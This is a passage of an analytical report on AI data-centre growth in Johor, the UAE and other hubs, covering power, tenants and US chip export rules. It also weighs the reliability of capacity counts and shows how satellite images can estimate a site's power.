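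OpenAI's partners tried to avoid the queue by building their own power stations. The most efficient gas turbines had waiting times of up to seven years, so Crusoe bought 29 smaller ones derived from jet engines. It finished the first two buildings at Abilene in a year, the fastest construction Cleanview has measured. The next two were due in March 2026, but Cleanview found that they were still not online in June, while Epoch AI estimates that they started in May. Crusoe's chief executive puts the company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt with the gas plants, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips or its own power station.

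New Carlisle used the grid and passed 1 GW first. Cleanview concludes that grid power was faster than on-site generation, but Colossus 2 is a strong counterexample because it relies on gas turbines and grew faster than either. SpaceXAI put those turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. How soon a site can get power probably matters more than where the power comes from. Johor could get it without waiting because the peninsula already had a surplus.

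**Committed tenants** explain much of the rest. At each of Abilene, New Carlisle and Stargate UAE, one company uses or plans to use most of the computing, so the developers could order several buildings at once. Johor's operators also tend to design halls for particular customers. DayOne has more than 1.5 GW of booked capacity across Asia Pacific and Europe, according to Converge Digest's *Singapore's DayOne Accelerates Growth with US$4.5 Billion Raise*. That is about four times what it was running in Johor in January 2026.

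Bangkok and Batam suggest that a hub needs both power and tenants to grow quickly. Thailand has plenty of power stations, but almost a quarter of Bangkok's colocation space is vacant. Batam has Oracle as a tenant, but Batam's utility has promised DayOne more power than two new gas plants could supply.

**Permission** set the pace in Singapore, and the lack of it has stopped individual projects elsewhere. New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW site in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres. Permission has mattered much less in the UAE, where the government backs the developers and controls the land.

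**Finance** did not obviously limit growth in Johor until recently. DayOne completed a US$4.5 billion raise led by existing investors, and seven banks doubled its Johor loan in October. In the United States, Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's expansion found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more AI computing. Sentiment in Malaysia changed in November because of chips.

### American chip licences

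Most of the chips these AI sites need come from American companies, chiefly Nvidia, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may receive them. Since late 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In January 2025 the Biden administration replaced this requirement with a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. The November 2026 rule formally withdraws the worldwide system and restores the earlier licence requirement.

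The first large approvals for the Gulf's own AI companies came in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Each allotment would fill roughly 50 to 70 MW. Stargate UAE's first two buildings, which total 200 MW, need about 100,000 chips, judging by Abilene, where one 103 MW building holds 50,000. Epoch AI says reported agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire just that many top Nvidia chips a year. The full gigawatt would need perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 chips, depending on how much power each one uses, which would take three to five years to acquire at that rate. Unless the United States raises the limit, chip supply could delay Stargate UAE as much as construction does.

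Malaysia faced looser American rules until this year. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips, install them in Johor and rent the computing power to a Chinese customer, without the chips going to China or to a Chinese owner.

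Malaysia's own permit rule did little about this. Since July 2025, anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has had to get a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The rule is aimed at smuggling and doesn't stop a Chinese company from using chips that stay in Johor.

The American rule of 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets the pace in two ways. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them, unless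 the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. American companies still have to meet reporting requirements.

The threshold for "significant" is very low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from another law firm, gives it as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800, and the threshold equals:

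12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 1 MW of IT power at the density of Nusajaya's first two buildings. If Epoch AI's estimate of 584,000 H100-equivalents is right, the whole campus has more than 750 times the threshold capacity. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network.

The rule also covers chips that arrived legally years ago. An owner who starts supplying a Chinese customer above the threshold needs a licence at that point. Owners who were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. BIS is taking comments until January, so some details could still change.

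The limit on supplying Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show users. This exemption could matter a lot in Johor. Social media companies accounted for most of the capacity customers took up there in the first half of 2025, so ByteDance could probably keep running some of its recommendations there. However, the exemption appears to cover only that limit, and a Malaysian operator would still need a licence to import new chips for the same work.

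BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. There had already been allegations of this in Johor. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a YTL data centre there.

### What the rule could do to Johor

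AI accounted for roughly 330 MW, or 30%, of Johor's live capacity in mid-2026. That is a reasonable upper estimate of the capacity at risk in halls already open, although some halls let to social media companies may also hold affected chips. The actual exposure is probably smaller, because some AI tenants may not be Chinese and BIS may grant some licences.

Future projects are in more danger. On 13 November, two days before BIS released the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quoted bankers as saying that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. Banks were presumably reacting to the smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders are reassessing their risks, after Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre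 and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year. The industry already faced questions about financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

If the pause lasts, it should start to show in Johor's live capacity around late 2027, because a building takes most of a year to finish. The 602 MW already under construction in mid-2026 is less vulnerable to a lack of finance, but some of it could still lose its intended tenants.

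Malaysia's government has chosen to comply. It plans to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once it officially receives them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It has good reason to comply, because BIS says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

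The rule could also change who builds data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle can still bring chips for their own use into all five countries without the new destination licence, while DayOne and YTL cannot. Microsoft had the largest pipeline of any company in Johor in mid-2025, so American demand could replace part of what Johor loses. Oracle's campus in Batam looks fairly safe, provided Oracle does not sell too much of its computing to Chinese customers. India is not on the list, so chips going to Jamnagar do not need the new destination licence.

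### How a licence can leave a finished building empty

A developer normally builds the hall, while the tenant or a cloud company buys the chips on a separate schedule. Construction can start on the basis of a lease, before anyone has a licence for the chips, and it takes long enough that the rules may change before the building opens.

Suppose a Singaporean company builds a 100 MW hall in Johor for a Chinese AI company. Once contractors have finished the hall, TNB has connected it and engineers have tested the cooling, it is live capacity, but the racks stay empty if BIS refuses an export licence for the chips. If the rules change after the chips are installed, the owner may have to stop the Chinese customer's work and look for another tenant, or apply for a licence and hope to get it in time.

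At Epoch AI's typical costs, each gigawatt of server power requires about $44 billion, including $30 billion for chips and other IT hardware. The empty 100 MW hall would therefore have cost about $1.4 billion, not counting the $3 billion of hardware that never arrived. TNB's charges for unused power would be tiny by comparison. The greater danger is that the tenant stops paying rent, so lenders want to know who will use a hall before they finance it.

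A new tenant could fill the hall within months if the hall's cooling and power suit the tenant's chips. If the operator designed the hall around its first customer, it may need expensive changes. The UAE has a similar problem on a larger scale. Stargate UAE's first two buildings need almost three times as many chips as the United States approved for G42 in November 2025, so G42 and its partners will need further approvals to fill them, even if every building opens on time.

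## How far can published figures be trusted?

Published counts of Johor's live capacity are good enough to show that it has grown very quickly, but their definitions vary a lot. For the first half of 2026, the counts range from 476 MW to 1,110 MW, and totals that include future sites range from about 3 GW to 9.7 GW. The totals differ mostly because they use different definitions. Different dates explain part of the spread in live capacity, but one low count remains unexplained. Electricity data rule out the most extreme figures but don't show which of the others is right.

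### Rival counts of Johor

The property firms CBRE and JLL give lower figures for live capacity than Cushman & Wakefield. CBRE's *2026 Asia Pacific Data Centre Trends & Outlook* (2026) puts Johor at 476 MW in the first quarter. Ong (2026), in *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*, reports JLL's figure of 850 MW completed as of April.

| Tracker and date | Live, MW | Under construction, MW | Other pipeline, MW | Total, MW |
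|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC Byte, July 2025 | 487 | 324 | 4,964 | 5,775 |
| Cushman & Wakefield, mid-2025 | about 561 | 422 | 1,324 | about 2,307 |
| Knight Frank, mid-2025, in W.Media | – | – | – | 5,800 |
| DC Byte, early 2026 | – | – | – | 6,521 |
| CBRE, first quarter of 2026 | 476 | In next column | over 2,500 | over 2,976 |
| JLL, April 2026, in Ong | 850 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 5,350 |
| Knight Frank, mid-2026 | 1,110 | In next column | 8,542 | 9,652 |
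| Cushman & Wakefield, mid-2026, in Yaacob | 1,110 | 602 | 2,486 | 4,198 |

The largest gap in mid-2025 is the easiest to explain, because it comes almost entirely from early-stage capacity. DC Byte's total was two and a half times Cushman & Wakefield's, but it included 3,491 MW of early-stage capacity, which Cushman & Wakefield counts only if an operator has committed to it. Without that capacity, DC Byte's total falls to 2,284 MW, within 1% of Cushman & Wakefield's. The same comparison at the start of 2025 gives 1,479 MW for DC Byte and about 1,449 MW for Cushman & Wakefield. The two firms therefore agreed closely on how much capacity was live or reasonably firm.

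The firms agreed less on how far along the capacity was. DC Byte counted about 100 MW less under construction, probably because its definition is narrower. It also counted about 74 MW less live capacity, perhaps because the firms differed on how to count a few newly opened halls.

JLL's 850 MW is only 5% below Cushman & Wakefield's count for the end of 2025, so it may be a few months old. If it does describe April, the gap is closer to 150 MW. Ong also reports that Johor added 574 MW over five years and grew by 5,262%, which implies that capacity rose from 11 MW to only 585 MW. The 585 MW may be older or cover fewer sites than the 850 MW, but Ong doesn't explain the difference.

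JLL's figure of 1,800 MW under construction is three times Cushman & Wakefield's, perhaps because JLL counts a whole campus once work starts on the first building. JLL's own forecast fits this explanation. JLL expected Malaysia's capacity to grow by 1,030 MW, from 1,025 MW in 2025 (the figure in TechNave) to 2,055 MW by the end of 2026. Even if all of that growth happened in Johor, it would equal 57% of the 1,800 MW.

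CBRE's figure of 476 MW is the hardest to explain. DayOne alone reported 390 MW in service in January 2026, which would leave 86 MW for all other operators in the state combined. Epoch AI now attributes almost as much capacity to DayOne's Nusajaya campus as CBRE does to all of Johor. CBRE seems unlikely to be using a narrower definition everywhere, because it counts more capacity than Knight Frank in Melbourne (580 MW against 443 MW) and Seoul (869 MW against 738 MW). Its Johor figure is close to DC Byte's for July 2025, so CBRE may have used old data.

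Growth rates also differ between trackers. CBRE reports that Johor's live capacity grew by 53% in 2025, whereas Cushman & Wakefield's counts imply growth of 124%.

### Is Knight Frank's 1,110 MW a separate count?

Knight Frank and Cushman & Wakefield give the same live capacity to the nearest megawatt, and the same colocation vacancy rate of 0.7%. Two independent counts that could each fall anywhere in a 100 MW range would match to the nearest megawatt about one time in a hundred. The match is more surprising because Knight Frank, in its Indian research, defines live capacity as built capacity "available to lease", while Cushman & Wakefield includes sites that cloud companies build for themselves.

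Knight Frank can't have copied the number from Cushman & Wakefield's release, which Foo published on 5 August, because the property news site EdgeProp had already reported the number on 31 July. Knight Frank says Johor had over 1 GW of live capacity at the start of 2026, about 100 MW more than Cushman & Wakefield counted. Their pipeline figures differ by more than 5 GW, and their figures for Bangkok differ by 2 MW.

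Cushman & Wakefield and Knight Frank may have arrived at the same figure for Johor land sales from the same public information. Cushman & Wakefield lists three sales to data-centre developers in the second quarter of 2026, covering 164.6 acres for US$254 million, or just over RM1 billion. Knight Frank counts RM1 billion of disclosed sales in the first half of the year, covering 163.6 acres. Both firms probably counted the same three deals.

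Other trackers also work from public material. *Data centre database* (Langham, 2026) lists planning portals, regulators, investors, equipment vendors and local newspapers among Analysys Mason's sources. If an operator overstates what it has running, several trackers can easily repeat the error.

Knight Frank's earlier figures probably came from DC Byte. Digitalisation World's *Knight Frank and DC Byte expand data centre research* describes a joint report by the two firms on Asia-Pacific markets. Knight Frank's 5.8 GW for mid-2025 is DC Byte's 5,775 MW, rounded. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* reproduces a Knight Frank table that gives Johor 396.9 MW in 2024, almost the same as the 397 MW DC Byte counted in January 2025.

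Knight Frank's 1,110 MW should not be treated as independent confirmation of Cushman & Wakefield's figure, although none of this proves that Knight Frank borrowed the number. The agreement between DC Byte and Cushman & Wakefield in 2025 is better evidence, because the two firms reached similar totals but divided them differently between stages.

### How 10 MW became 1,500 MW

Several publications have reported that Johor's data-centre capacity went from 10 MW to more than 1,500 MW in three years. An October 2024 article with that headline, based on DC Byte figures, says in its second paragraph that the 1,500 MW includes projects under construction, committed or still at an early stage.

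Published capacity figures can be unclear about whether they include data centres that are not yet operating. *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (Chandler, 2025) said that capacity "surged to over 1,500 megawatts last year" and described capacity as the power that facilities "can provide", which a reader would naturally take to mean working data centres. *Can the data centre goldrush go green*, by the law firm Mallesons, was more careful. It compared 10 MW of live supply with 1.6 to 2 GW across all stages, so readers can at least see that the starting and ending figures measure different things.

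No count of live capacity supports the claim. DC Byte had 397 MW live in January 2025, about a quarter of the 1,500 MW, and Johor had still not reached 1,500 MW in mid-2026 by any tracker's count. The error also makes growth look much faster:

| Comparison | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW live to 1,500 MW at all stages, in three years | 150-fold | 5 months |
| 10 MW live to 397 MW live, in four years | 40-fold | 9 months |

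The second row is still extraordinary growth, though it depends heavily on the tiny starting figure.

The same thing happened on a larger scale a year later. The Star's *Low data centre vacancy in Johor even as capacity doubles* reported that "total capacity" had nearly doubled to 5.8 GW by mid-2025. W.Media called the same figure "aggregate supply", which is more accurate but not much clearer to outsiders. Both mentioned that the figure included 2 GW of new announcements, and DC Byte counted only 8% of the total as live.

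### Checking the counts against electricity

TNB's data-centre load is a useful check on counts that rely on operators' announcements. It covers the whole peninsula, so it has to be compared with national capacity, almost all of which is there. The two are related as follows:

live capacity = load ÷ (PUE × share of live capacity in use)

Focus Malaysia reported a load of 1,054 MW in March 2026. Assuming a PUE of 1.4, computing equipment drew about 753 MW of that. Live capacity was probably a good deal larger, because few data centres run at full load. The table shows estimates of live capacity under different assumptions.

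| PUE | Computing equipment in use, MW | Live capacity if 80% is in use, MW | Live capacity if 60% is in use, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 878 | 1,098 | 1,464 |
| 1.4 | 753 | 941 | 1,255 |
| 1.6 | 659 | 823 | 1,098 |

Raising the PUE from 1.2 to 1.6 lowers each estimate by a quarter. The share of capacity in use matters about as much and is harder to know, because operators rarely publish it.

The national counts fall within or close to this range. AMRO gives 860–1,000 MW for the end of 2025. *Malaysia to become one of Asia Pacific's biggest data centre markets* (Nair, 2025) reports a JLL count of 835 MW in early November, and JLL's figure for the year was 1,025 MW. The load was lower then, at about 850 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, that would mean about 607 MW of equipment in use, or 59–71% of the year-end counts from AMRO and JLL.

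Cushman & Wakefield's counts imply that Johor had about 1,000 MW in March 2026. The rest of Malaysia had 118 MW in mid-2024, so the national total was probably at least 1,120 MW. On that basis, about 67% of that capacity was in use, with a range from 59% at a PUE of 1.6 to 78% at a PUE of 1.2. These shares are plausible for a market where many halls are new.

The check also works for early 2024. Kenanga (2026), a Malaysian stockbroker, says the load had risen sixfold since then to reach 850 MW. It would therefore have started at about 140 MW, enough for 100 MW of computing equipment, which is roughly half of the 194 MW of such equipment that Malaysia then had. The share in use seems to have risen gradually as customers filled their halls. If Cushman & Wakefield had been adding large amounts of nonexistent capacity to its count, the share would probably have fallen.

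CBRE's count of 476 MW for Johor is hard to reconcile with other published figures. If it was right and three-quarters of Malaysia's capacity was in use, the rest of the country would have needed 528 MW. AMRO lists 107 MW in Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, in 2024, and another 379 MW planned there. Even if all the planned capacity had opened by March 2026, the total would have been 486 MW, still short of the 528 MW needed.

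Electricity data are consistent with both JLL's 850 MW and the roughly 1,000 MW that Cushman & Wakefield's counts imply for about the same time. After adding 118 MW of capacity elsewhere, JLL's figure would mean that 78% of capacity was in use, and Cushman & Wakefield's 67%. The load data may leave out some small sites, because TNB lists 36 operating data centres and AMRO's table has 54 for 2024. This probably makes little difference, since most of the smaller sites are in Klang Valley, where 37 sites had only 107 MW in total.

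### The hype index

Analysys Mason has a measure of how far announcements run ahead of likely construction, which it calls a hype index:

hype index = announced pipeline ÷ new live capacity expected over the next five years

An index of two means Analysys Mason expects half of the announced pipeline to open within five years. The consultancy considers a value of around two reasonable because developers build large campuses in phases and often wait for customers before starting the next phase. Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines and India score well above two, so Analysys Mason expects much of their announced capacity to remain unbuilt.

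It gives two practical reasons to doubt published figures: some projects had not broken ground almost two years after they were announced, and some developers had overestimated capacity by estimating it from the size of their land, without a technical assessment.

The index is a useful idea, but outsiders can't easily check it because the denominator is Analysys Mason's own forecast. The numerator depends on which tracker supplies the pipeline. If Johor keeps adding 440 MW a year, its average since mid-2024 by Cushman & Wakefield's count, it will add 2,200 MW in five years.

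| Source of the pipeline | Pipeline, MW | Hype index for Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield, mid-2026, in Yaacob | 3,088 | 1.4 |
| JLL, April 2026, in Ong | 4,500 | 2.0 |
| DC Byte, July 2025 | 5,288 | 2.4 |
| Knight Frank, mid-2026 | 8,542 | 3.9 |

With the same forecast of what companies will build, Johor looks cautious in the first row and badly overhyped in the last. Comparisons between countries are therefore meaningful only if their pipelines are counted by the same rules. Even then, a high index can reflect either projects that will never happen or large campuses that will take ten years to build.

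Cushman & Wakefield tries to deal with the problem earlier. It says it has been "calibrating" planned and early-stage projects in its market ranking to keep them realistic. That probably makes the ranking more useful, but it adds another judgement that outsiders can't see.

### Which governments and utilities publish electricity data?

Malaysia publishes more figures than most of the new hubs do. Stockbrokers report TNB's data-centre load every quarter, the energy ministry gives the number of connected sites and their maximum demand, and the Energy Commission gives data centres' share of consumption.

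These figures are still easy to misread. Kenanga writes that "total completed capacity" has reached 4,500 MW, about four times any tracker's live count for Malaysia. The number is so much higher because it refers to the supply TNB has finished connecting. Bernama uses the clearer term "planned supply capacity" for the same figure.

The Star's *Data centres account for 9.28% of total electricity consumption* (2026) presents a weekly record as the current share. According to AsiaOne, the average was 7%, so using 9.28% to estimate annual consumption would overstate it by about a third.

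Ireland goes further than Malaysia by publishing official statistics on data centres' metered electricity use. Knight Frank cites them in reporting that data centres used 23% of the country's electricity in 2025. Singapore's government has given annual totals in answers to parliament, but the totals for 2019 and 2020 are now of little help in tracking recent growth.

Figures for the Gulf states are harder to check, because it is unclear whether any Gulf utility regularly publishes the load from data centres. The 3 terawatt-hours quoted for the UAE in 2025 is only an estimate by Wood Mackenzie. Load data could also help show whether the Saudi ministry's 467 MW includes cooling. If it covers only IT equipment, the sites could draw about 650 MW in total at a PUE of 1.4. A reading above 467 MW would show that the figure excludes cooling, since the sites could not otherwise draw that much, but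 a lower reading would be consistent with either definition.

### What company filings and loans add

Kenanga says strict confidentiality agreements often hide the timing of projects in Malaysia, and that announcements by listed construction companies help supply the missing information. A contractor that wins a large job usually has to tell its shareholders, even if the data centre's customer wants to remain anonymous. The notice is good evidence that a project has moved past planning, but the contract value doesn't show how many megawatts will open or when.

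Land sales give earlier signs of where data centres may be built. In the second quarter of 2026 the listed developer Paragon Globe sold 65 acres in Nusajaya to DayOne for US$98 million, and Eco World sold 50 acres to a company called KNBDC Malaysia Five for US$71 million. The first sale shows where DayOne may expand. It is hard to tell from the second buyer's name who will run the site, and neither sale identifies a tenant.

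Loans are more informative when they are tied to a specific phase. Princeton Digital Group borrowed US$280 million for the first 52 MW of its Sedenak campus, or US$5.4 million per megawatt. Yondr borrowed US$150 million for its first phase at Sedenak. If that phase is the 24 MW it had under construction in mid-2024, the loan came to US$6.3 million per megawatt.

These ratios give a rough idea of what larger loans might pay for. The Star's *Johor to host 60% of Malaysia's total data centre capacity by 2030* (2025) reports that DayOne raised RM15 billion in June 2025, half as an Islamic financing facility and half as an offshore loan of US$1.7 billion. At the other two companies' ratios, the total of about US$3.4 billion would pay for 540 to 630 MW. DayOne had 390 MW in service seven months later and was building more, so the estimate is about the right size.

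A capacity estimate based on the loan could still be well off, because some of the money may have paid for land or repaid older debt. If DayOne borrowed the full construction cost, at about US$10 million per megawatt, the loan would cover only 340 MW. Lenders also release money in stages, so it is hard to tell from the signing date when a hall will open. The banks probably know much more, since they have to check the leases, permits and construction schedule before they lend, but those documents are normally private.

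## What can satellite images show, and what do they miss?

Satellite images can show when work on a large data centre starts and how far it has got. Once the cooling equipment is in place, analysts can also use them to estimate the site's power, usually to between 30% below and 40% above the true figure. Ordinary images don't show which chips are inside, who uses them or how heavily. In Johor and the UAE, slow publication was usually a bigger problem than the limits of the images. After work became visible, outside groups took at least five months to publish an image-based analysis of Stargate UAE, and about two years or more for two other sites.

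### What appears, and in what order

Most of this work uses electro-optical images, which record sunlight and look like ordinary photographs from above. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-metre pixels, and companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell much sharper ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a former contributor to Epoch AI's directory, describes the usual order of data-centre construction. The table combines the study's stages with Epoch AI's advice on image resolution. The resolution for foundations and steel is inferred from the study's images.

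| Stage | What an image shows | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Bare ground, fences, new roads | 10 m |
| Layout and foundations | Outline of the halls, then concrete | Better than 1 m |
| Steel frame | Thin metal lines above the foundations | Better than 1 m |
| Roof and cladding | A large, flat, usually pale roof | 10 m for the roof |
| Substations, generators, cooling towers | Transformers, rows of boxes, large round fans | 0.5 m |
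| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | 0.3 m or better |
| Commissioning | Very little | – |

A 100,000-square-metre site fills about 1,000 of Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels, enough to spot cleared land or a new roof. Epoch AI has traced the outlines of three American campuses on these free images. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across is smaller than one of those pixels, but would be about 18 pixels wide in an image with 30-centimetre resolution. Chiller fans are smaller still, so counting them requires the sharpest commercial images.

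Data centres and warehouses can both have big flat roofs. A data centre is recognisable by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, while a warehouse has trucks and loading bays around its edges. These patterns come mostly from American sites and don't always hold elsewhere. In hot, dry countries such as the UAE, the substation may be indoors. AirTrunk's site in Johor looks more like the American ones, and its cooling towers were plainly visible in April 2025.

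Analysts usually need to know roughly where to look. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then turns to satellite images. It learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times, searched the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. It has also found sites by accident, including an Amazon site and a Microsoft site it came across while looking for one of Meta's.

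### From cooling fans to megawatts

Since practically all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, a site's cooling capacity is a good guide to its power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat each type removes, given the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

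total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is slightly above one, because the cooling system also has to remove heat from lights and power equipment.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons a minute carry away 4.396 kilowatts of heat, so the permitted capacity is:

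144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. The building's IT power must be lower than its cooling capacity. Assuming Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it can estimate power without using the fans. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then adds 14% for other computing equipment. It considers this method more trustworthy, but companies rarely publish the number of chips.

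### How large is the error?

The match at Omaha is better than usual. Cooling equipment can run at different settings, so its real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, but Epoch AI's predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of a comparison figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit the comparison figures, so they are not a fully independent test. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

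Epoch AI puts the first six buildings of DayOne's second phase at Nusajaya at 240 MW. The model's usual error, a factor of 1.4, gives a range of 171 to 336 MW, which DayOne's own statements narrow to between 212 and 320 MW. The error matters less when a market is growing fast. Johor's capacity has doubled every eleven months since mid-2024, so a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth.

The range was wider at Colossus, the first Memphis site of SpaceXAI (then called xAI). The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave 200–500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The published figure is well inside that range, but a planner could not use so wide a range to determine whether the site needed another large substation. The published figure is also an imperfect check on the estimate, because it matches the grid supply that xAI had requested,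 and the site also had gas turbines.

Substations gave a tighter estimate there. The local utility had said that one would supply 150 MW, and a third substation looked about the same size in a later image. The utility's plans confirmed that the third would also supply about 150 MW.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat per fan. It therefore calculated 1.5 GW for the site, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, has none, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it.

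Epoch AI reduces these errors by combining sources. For Abilene, it has six, which put each building's total power between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. It has less evidence for the new hubs. Its *Google Omaha* entry draws on regulatory filings, but its entries for Nusajaya and Stargate UAE list none. For Stargate UAE, it gives the type of cooling as "unknown" and doesn't mention its cooling model. The 200 MW for the first two buildings therefore seems to be the developers' own figure, and the image only helps to date it.

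Counting cooling units across Johor could help settle the disagreement between market trackers. If the errors at each of the state's 17 projects operating in late 2025 were independent, they would largely cancel out, and the total would probably be within about 10% of the truth. That is close enough to choose between CBRE's 476 MW and Cushman & Wakefield's 1,110 MW, though perhaps not between Cushman & Wakefield and JLL. The errors might not be independent, because a mistake about one operator's standard equipment would recur at all its sites. Epoch AI's directory covers at least two Johor campuses, Nusajaya and Kempas, but both belong to DayOne.

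### Ajman: press releases against images

Khazna's 100 MW site in the emirate of Ajman is the best-documented case in the new hubs. The Federation of American Scientists' study compares the company's announcements with images from 2024 and 2025.

| Date | What the images show | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Two construction clearings and temporary storage units | Nothing yet |
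| October 2024 | The site's outline and disturbed ground | It had broken ground and would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 |
| April 2025 | Foundations still unfinished in the east | The "steel structures" were complete; the first phase was due in December 2026 |
| Late May and June 2025 | Pale material, probably concrete, over the foundation layer | – |
| August 2025 | Steel nearly finished, with the eastern end still open | – |
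| November 2025 | Roof well advanced | – |

Khazna's October 2024 claim that it had broken ground was accurate. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the edge of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image taken a month later shows that the line was the start of a road.

The claim about steel was almost certainly wrong in the ordinary sense of the words. Contractors had 18 days to make progress between the image of 3 April and the press release of 21 April. But they were still working on the foundations in late May, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, four months after Khazna said it was done. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It could also have meant steel that contractors had made elsewhere and not yet put up, although this explanation is not in the study.

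The original opening date looks unrealistic even without the later images. Khazna said the project would take 15 months, but the study gives 18 to 30 months as typical from concept to commissioning. Fifteen months from the October 2024 announcement would be January 2026, which is after the promised quarter. Both statements can be true only if Khazna was counting from about June 2024, when the construction yards were already there.

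In November 2024, less than a year before the planned date, the site had little more than a road. An analyst watching it could have doubted the date then, five months before Khazna changed it. But the study is retrospective, so nobody got that warning from it at the time.

Khazna's revised date of December 2026 was much better. The study judged it realistic, and on 8 December 2026 Nagraj reported that the company was set to deliver the site. The early press releases were poor evidence of progress, and without images outsiders would have had trouble telling that the later forecast was more reliable.

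### How late were outsiders?

For three sites, the next table shows when work became visible, when the developer announced the project, and when an outside group published an analysis based on images. Some dates are only limits, because Epoch AI doesn't give the date each entry first appeared. It launched its directory on 4 November 2025 with 13 American sites, so its entries for Johor and the UAE must be later. The Federation of American Scientists' study mentions a satellite launch on 30 March 2026.

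| | Ajman | Nusajaya, second phase | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work visible | 3 May 2024 or earlier | June 2023 | 9 June 2025 |
| Project announced | 15 October 2024 | Unclear | 15 May 2025 |
| Outside analysis published | After 30 March 2026 | Between November 2025 and October 2026 | Between November 2025 and November 2026 |
| Delay after work became visible | At least 23 months | 29 to 40 months | 5 to 17 months |

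Ajman is the only one of the three sites where satellite images clearly showed activity before the announcement, by a little over five months. But nobody looking at the two fenced yards there in May 2024 could have known they were for a data centre, especially with a housing development next door. At Stargate UAE, the announcement came 25 days before land clearing began, so watching for new construction would have given no earlier warning.

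The announcement of Nusajaya's second phase is harder to date, because DayOne may have announced it long before the first buildings were running. Outsiders had some information by 2023, when DC Byte was already counting GDS's capacity in Johor. The 29 to 40 months is therefore the wait for a public estimate based on images, rather than for any sign that the campus existed.

At least 50 MW had already been running for ten months or more when that estimate appeared. Epoch AI published its estimate for Stargate UAE before the first buildings were finished. Three sites are too few to establish a trend, but estimates for newer projects should appear with less delay now that a public directory exists. The directory covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at launch, and Epoch AI estimates that it now covers 46%, with a 90% range of 30–79%.

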